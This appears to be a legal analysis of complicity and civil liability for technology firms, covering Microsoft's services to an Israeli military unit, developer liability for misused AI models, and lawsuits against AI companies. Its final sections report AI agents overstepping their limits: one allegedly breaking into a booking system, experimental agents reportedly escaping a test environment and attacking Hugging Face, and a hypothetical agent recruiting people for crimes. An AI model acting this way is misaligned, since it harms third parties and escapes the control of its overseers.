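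The Resource Centre asked Microsoft to respond to the December letter and received no answer. Days after the letter, 26% of shareholders supported a proposal calling for better human rights checks on customers in conflict zones. The board had opposed it, saying its processes were already robust and the law firm Covington & Burling was reviewing them. Microsoft has also promised to strengthen its contract reviews and give employees ways to raise concerns, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

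### How the Microsoft allegations compare with van Anraat's case

Van Anraat's TDG had no apparent lawful use in Iraq, whereas any army has many lawful uses for cloud storage and translation software, from payroll to attacks on legitimate military targets. In this respect Microsoft's products are more like the rifles in Kouwenhoven's case. But if Microsoft's engineers designed the separate storage area for Unit 8200 to hold the intercepted calls of a whole population, the company could not easily describe it as an ordinary product that a customer misused.

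Both suppliers knew their customer. Van Anraat hid where his goods were going, while Microsoft contracted with the defence ministry of a state that many Western governments also supply. But Microsoft allegedly worked much more closely with its customer than van Anraat did with his. The groups say it sold the ministry 19,000 hours of engineering support in the first nine months of the war, and that its engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200.

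Van Anraat also made the sales himself, so the courts had to examine only one man's state of mind. In a large company, the engineer who understands a system may know nothing about the customer's operations, and the executive who approves the contract may understand neither. Coco discusses this as the "problem of many hands". The groups allege that Nadella met Unit 8200's commander in 2021 and supported the partnership. Even if he did, that was two years before the war and would not prove that he knew about any later crime.

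There were many public warnings in both cases. The UN condemned Iraq's use of gas while van Anraat was trading. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to prevent acts of genocide in Gaza, without deciding whether any had taken place. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and Access Now, a digital rights group, warned technology companies about aiding and abetting. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. Microsoft's employees had been protesting since at least 2024.

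These warnings concern what the customer was doing, but a prosecutor would also have to show that someone at Microsoft knew its services were helping. This was relatively easy to show for van Anraat because mustard gas cannot be made without its ingredients. For Microsoft, it would depend on the service. After the reports of August 2025 and its own findings in September, the company would find it difficult to claim ignorance about the storage of phone calls, but these are much weaker evidence of what it knew about messaging software for the air force. Complicity in genocide would be even harder to prove, as it was against van Anraat.

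Van Anraat kept delivering for about two years after he certainly knew, whereas Microsoft cut off part of one unit's access. The groups say there is no indication that Microsoft stopped serving the other units, so they consider its potential liability ongoing. Whether they are right depends on what those units do with the services, since supplying an army is not itself a crime.

The largest gap is the link between the product and a particular crime. Dutch prosecutors tied van Anraat's TDG to nine named attacks, but the groups do not connect Microsoft's services to any named strike. For example, they describe an attack on the Nuseirat refugee camp in June 2024 that killed at least 270 Palestinians, but do not allege that the army used Azure to plan it. They argue that the army needed companies like Microsoft for the campaign as a whole because Israel's own computer systems could not cope with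 the data. This argument resembles the looser test that Sluiter and Yau criticised in the van Anraat appeal, and it is weaker here because Israel also used other cloud companies.

Digital records could make it easier to link a supplier's product to a particular attack. Once TDG has gone into a bomb, nobody can tell which supplier it came from, but a log might show that an officer searched the stored calls an hour before a strike. Prosecutors would still have to obtain the log, probably from the army, and prove that the strike was a war crime.

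The Dutch case could become directly relevant because most of the data was reportedly kept in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands. The groups use this to argue that Microsoft broke European data protection law. Dutch prosecutors could also use it to argue that part of the help took place in the Netherlands. If a court agreed, it would apply Article 48, under which van Anraat was convicted.

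### A service that continues after the sale

Once van Anraat's TDG reached Iraq, he no longer controlled it. If he had first learned about the gas after his last delivery, he would not have been guilty, because an accomplice must have the required state of mind when he gives the help. A cloud company provides its service every day, so if it discovers in the third year of a contract that the customer is using the service for crimes, everything it provides from then on is help given knowingly. Coco's example of a supplier who "maintains" an AI system fits this situation.

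The supplier can also cut off the customer, as Microsoft did when it disabled Unit 8200's services. A company that instead keeps the servers running and sends engineers is acting, so prosecutors would not have to rely on its failure to intervene. This matters because criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only where there was a duty to act, and Microsoft might argue that it had no duty to police its customer.

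A continuing service may also weaken the case for liability, because a supplier that cuts off a customer soon after learning of crimes has good evidence that it never accepted them. Van Anraat had no such evidence. A partial withdrawal is more ambiguous. The company may have found nothing wrong with the remaining services, or it may have given up only what the press had exposed.

A supplier may also learn less about how a customer uses its AI than one would expect. Microsoft's review in May 2025 found no evidence of harm, and the company changed its position only after journalists had published details. The groups allege that the army ran a large share of Microsoft's AI services on air-gapped systems, which are cut off from the internet and public networks. A supplier may be unable to monitor or switch off software on such a system, which would make the sale more like a delivery of TDG. The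 groups treat the air-gapping as a sign of sensitive military use. They may be right, but the air-gapping also makes it harder to prove what Microsoft knew.

Suppliers have a reason not to monitor their customers if what they learn can make them liable. Conditional intent reduces this problem, because a court could treat a refusal to investigate a specific and credible warning as acceptance of the risk. The December letter does not prove its allegations, but it may matter most because Microsoft's executives can no longer claim that they were not told of them.

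Stopping supply may achieve little if the customer can go elsewhere. Israeli intelligence sources said that some of Unit 8200's data would move to Amazon's cloud. Under Dutch law, a supplier who carried on could not use the customer's ability to go elsewhere as a defence. Chiodo, writing about the ethics of technical work, says that finding a replacement takes time, and that the delay can prevent harm if the surveillance is no longer useful by the time someone else takes over.

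## Releasing a general-purpose model that strangers misuse

Van Anraat had one customer and knew what it was doing with his TDG. The developer of a general-purpose model, an AI model offered for many uses to many users, mostly does not know who its users are, only that some will try to do harm. Van Anraat's case is a weaker analogy here than for a company that supplies an army, because the Dutch courts convicted him on what he knew about a particular regime and its use of gas.

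### What counts as a considerable chance

Suppose a model has 100 million users, and one in ten million of them tries to use it for a grave crime, such as making a chemical weapon. The developer should expect about ten attempts. If the users act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is about 99.995%, even though the chance that any given user will make one is 0.00001%.

A developer has conditional intent only if it accepted a considerable chance of the crime, so the outcome depends on which of these figures a court uses. If the court looks at each user separately, the chance is negligible and the developer did not have conditional intent towards any of the ten crimes. If the court treats the release as a single act, that act is almost certain to help somebody attempt a grave crime, and a developer who knew the figures accepted that chance.

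Looking at each user separately fits the law of complicity better, because prosecutors have to prove a particular crime that the accomplice helped with, as they did with the nine gas attacks. Counting all users together would also make phone companies and car makers accomplices, since anyone with enough customers is almost certain to help a criminal. Van Anraat did not know which towns Iraq would bomb either, as a prosecutor could point out, but he knew who would do the bombing and that they were making gas from his TDG.

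The combined figure is harder to dismiss when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because publishing is a single decision that the developer cannot reverse. The figure also accounts for safeguards. If they stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts in the example, the chance that at least one would get through would fall from near certainty to about 10%, which a court might or might not call considerable.

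### The German study of child sexual abuse imagery

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines how German criminal law would treat people who provide a model that a user misuses to make sexual abuse images of children. In German law, as in Dutch law, conditional intent is enough for aiding and abetting.

Two computer scientists wrote a baseline scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and makes realistic abuse images with it. The developer trained the model with state-of-the-art safeguards but cannot control it after the download, and the terms of use do not mention such images. The researchers then varied the scenario, for example by moving the model to the developer's own servers or removing the safeguards. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's central office for cybercrime and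 two legal scholars assessed the scenarios separately. Some of their first answers differed, but they resolved all the differences by discussing them together.

One analysis of German criminal law concluded that the user is the principal offender and that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. In a company, that person is the legal representative, because German criminal law does not punish companies. The offence requires intent, so carelessness is not enough. The case against the developer therefore depends on evidence that he accepted the risk that users would generate abuse images.

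Safeguards are the most important evidence. If state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, a conviction for aiding and abetting is unlikely. Missing or outdated safeguards may show that the developer consciously accepted the risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues ask whether the model's overall risk was tolerable, not how likely a particular user was to offend, so in effect they use the combined figure from the invented example.

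The safeguards must be state of the art when the user gains access to the model. For a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, that means at every request. For a downloadable model, it means at the time of download, which may be years after publication. A researcher who leaves an old model in a permanent archive could therefore become liable as its safeguards fall behind. The researcher could argue, however, that he gave his help when he uploaded the model, and that only his state of mind at that time counts.

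Terms of use that forbid abuse images do not protect the developer, and prosecutors may use them as evidence that he foresaw and accepted the risk. The ban is good evidence of foresight but poor evidence of acceptance, because he may sincerely expect most users to obey it. It would count for more against a developer who did nothing to enforce it. Technical expertise can also count against a developer, because an expert will find it hard to say he trusted that nobody would misuse the model. The risk assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for the largest general-purpose models can count against him too, since they ought to identify this kind of misuse.

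Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosting models rather than releasing them for download, because a host can update the safeguards, block users or shut the service down. Hosting also lets the developer learn about crimes, and that knowledge creates duties. A host that unknowingly stores illegal images is not criminally liable for storing them, but must remove them without delay once it finds out. If the person responsible for the model knowingly sold users' histories containing such images, he could be a principal offender for distributing them.

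If someone else modifies a model and republishes it, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user. However, anyone whose contribution enabled the misuse may still be liable, including the original developer. The easiest case is a model modified specifically to produce abuse images, because its purpose proves the modifier's intent.

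These are the opinions of four lawyers, and other German lawyers might disagree. A defendant would cite the Federal Court of Justice's rule on neutral business assistance, under which a seller who merely thinks misuse is possible is normally not punishable. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI. The nearest precedent they found is from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had accessed abuse images through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

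### What carries over to weapons

Much of the reasoning would apply to a model that helps someone make a weapon. A court could ask whether the safeguards were up to date, who last modified the model, and whether the developer could have ended the user's access.

When a model produces an abuse image, the offence is complete and the image proves it. A user who gets instructions for making mustard gas, by contrast, still has to obtain the ingredients, make the gas and release it, and may fail or give up at any stage. If an attack does happen, prosecutors would have to show that the model's answers contributed to it and that the attacker was not relying on a textbook.

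Abuse images also have no lawful version that a developer needs to preserve, whereas chemists and doctors have good reasons to ask about toxic chemicals. A filter strict enough to stop every poisoner would also stop many chemists and doctors, so it is harder to say what level of risk is tolerable. Far fewer people try to make chemical weapons than abuse images, which weakens the inference that a developer must have accepted the misuse.

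A developer could be more exposed in one respect, because German law punishes some offences committed through negligence, including causing bodily harm, and treats everyone responsible for such an offence as a principal offender. If a model helped someone injure other people, prosecutors could in theory charge the developer with negligently causing bodily harm without proving conditional intent or complicity, but negligence would not support a charge of complicity in war crimes.

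### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Developers sometimes learn something about a particular user, which brings them closer to van Anraat's position. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nine people died, including the attacker. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

Lior (2026) reports in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that OpenAI's automated filters flagged the conversations, and that staff reviewed them and discussed whether to tell the police. They decided not to because they judged that the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a report, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. When Lior wrote in April, neither OpenAI nor the authorities had published what the user had written.

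These facts do not come close to complicity. They do not show that ChatGPT helped with the attack. The staff had grounds for concern about the user, but they knew much less about him than van Anraat knew about Iraq, and they suspended the account, whereas van Anraat kept delivering chemicals. Not calling the police was a failure to act, which could be criminal only if the staff had a legal duty to report.

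The claims that followed were about whether OpenAI should have intervened. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, suggested that the company might have been able to prevent the shooting. Lior asks whether its silence was negligent and turns to *Tarasoff*, a California case in which a psychiatric patient told his clinicians that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Twenty-nine American states now impose a duty to warn or protect, but a Canadian court would not have to follow their law.

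Lior favours a narrow duty of this kind for AI companies because they owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients, and their systems already flag dangerous conversations. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because staff had read the flagged material. But even trained therapists predict violence badly, and many threatening conversations don't identify a victim, unlike the threat against Tatiana Tarasoff.

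Suppose, again as an invented figure, that one in a hundred flagged users would attempt a grave crime. A flagged user would then be 100,000 times as likely to attempt one as the average user in the earlier example, yet 99 out of every 100 reports to the police would concern someone who was never going to. A broad duty could also encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they know nothing, although Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

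*Gavalas v. Google* may be a stronger case for such a duty. In the claim, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge account, but the father says that his son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it.

### Why most claims against developers are civil

Victims can bring a civil claim without waiting for a prosecutor, and can sue the company rather than an individual. The standard of proof is usually lower. Most importantly, they need not prove that the developer knew of or accepted a crime. In a negligence case the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, so a developer who never thought about misuse can still lose. Under strict liability the developer pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

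*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of how negligence might apply to misuse. A company releases a powerful model without properly testing how criminals could use it or adding effective safeguards. Someone then uses the model to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage, which effective safeguards would have prevented. The company might argue that the criminal's decision relieves it of responsibility. American courts increasingly accept that argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned about serious misuse for years. The same warnings would be weak evidence of complicity, because they show knowledge of a general danger rather than of a particular crime.

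Courts may still protect developers for policy reasons. Some have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and American states could take different approaches to AI.

The argument for strict liability is that a company that profits from a dangerous activity should pay for the harm it causes. An English court said in 1880 that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to cover the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Strict liability also spares victims the task of finding out what went wrong inside a company that knows far more than they do, and it gives developers a reason to take precautions beyond the usual standard.

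Ramakrishnan makes the main objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay, although it did nothing wrong and the same lessons helped many honest students. Developers capture only part of that benefit, so they might withdraw useful services if they had to pay for all the harm. They would also struggle to insure against every misuse of a model with so many uses.

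Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it is flexible enough to cover models that are stolen, downloadable or used only inside a company. He rejects the view of some in the industry that developers should never be liable for misuse. Negligence can be expensive to prove, though, and courts have little settled practice against which to judge AI companies. He suggests that an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit suicide, should be enough to put a case before a jury. This would help less when a criminal misuses a model, because the model may have done what the user asked.

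Both strict liability and negligence can discourage developers from investigating dangers, since what they find may later be used against them. Neither rule can fully deal with a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it has. These are good reasons for regulation as well as liability, but they do not favour strict liability over negligence. For misuse by strangers, negligence seems the better rule, provided courts are willing to require serious precautions against the gravest crimes.

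### Where the law stands in late 2026

Negligence is the only kind of civil liability for accidental harm that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful.

Product liability is a partial exception, because it sometimes makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of fault. No American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software. A criminal's misuse of a model that works as designed does not obviously make the model defective, so the directive may help victims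 of malfunctions more than victims of misuse.

Few cases have produced rulings. A federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which later settled. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits alleging wrongful death, mental distress or public nuisance. Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

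### Harm that nobody asked for

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can also do harm that no human wanted. Axios reported that a user in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and that his agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. If the user neither wanted nor expected this, he did not intentionally commit a crime. The agent is not a legal person and cannot be convicted. Without a principal offender, the developer cannot be an accomplice. Van Anraat's conviction is not a precedent for such a case, because the Dutch judges first had to find that Iraqi leaders had committed war crimes.

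Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that exceeds its user's lawful instructions and hires people online who unknowingly carry out parts of a crime. He calls this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. To close the gap, he proposes strict-liability criminal offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent, but courts could convict developers who had taken every reasonable precaution. Civil liability can compensate victims without a criminal conviction, and California has already barred defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

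California's own suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns harm of this kind. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

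California is suing for public nuisance and under the state's unfair competition law, which does not require it to identify a criminal. It seeks civil penalties and a court order to stop the dangerous practices. Product liability would fit the attack poorly, because OpenAI had not sold or released the experimental models.

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This reply may help OpenAI if its precautions were as good as other labs', but it will also make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.
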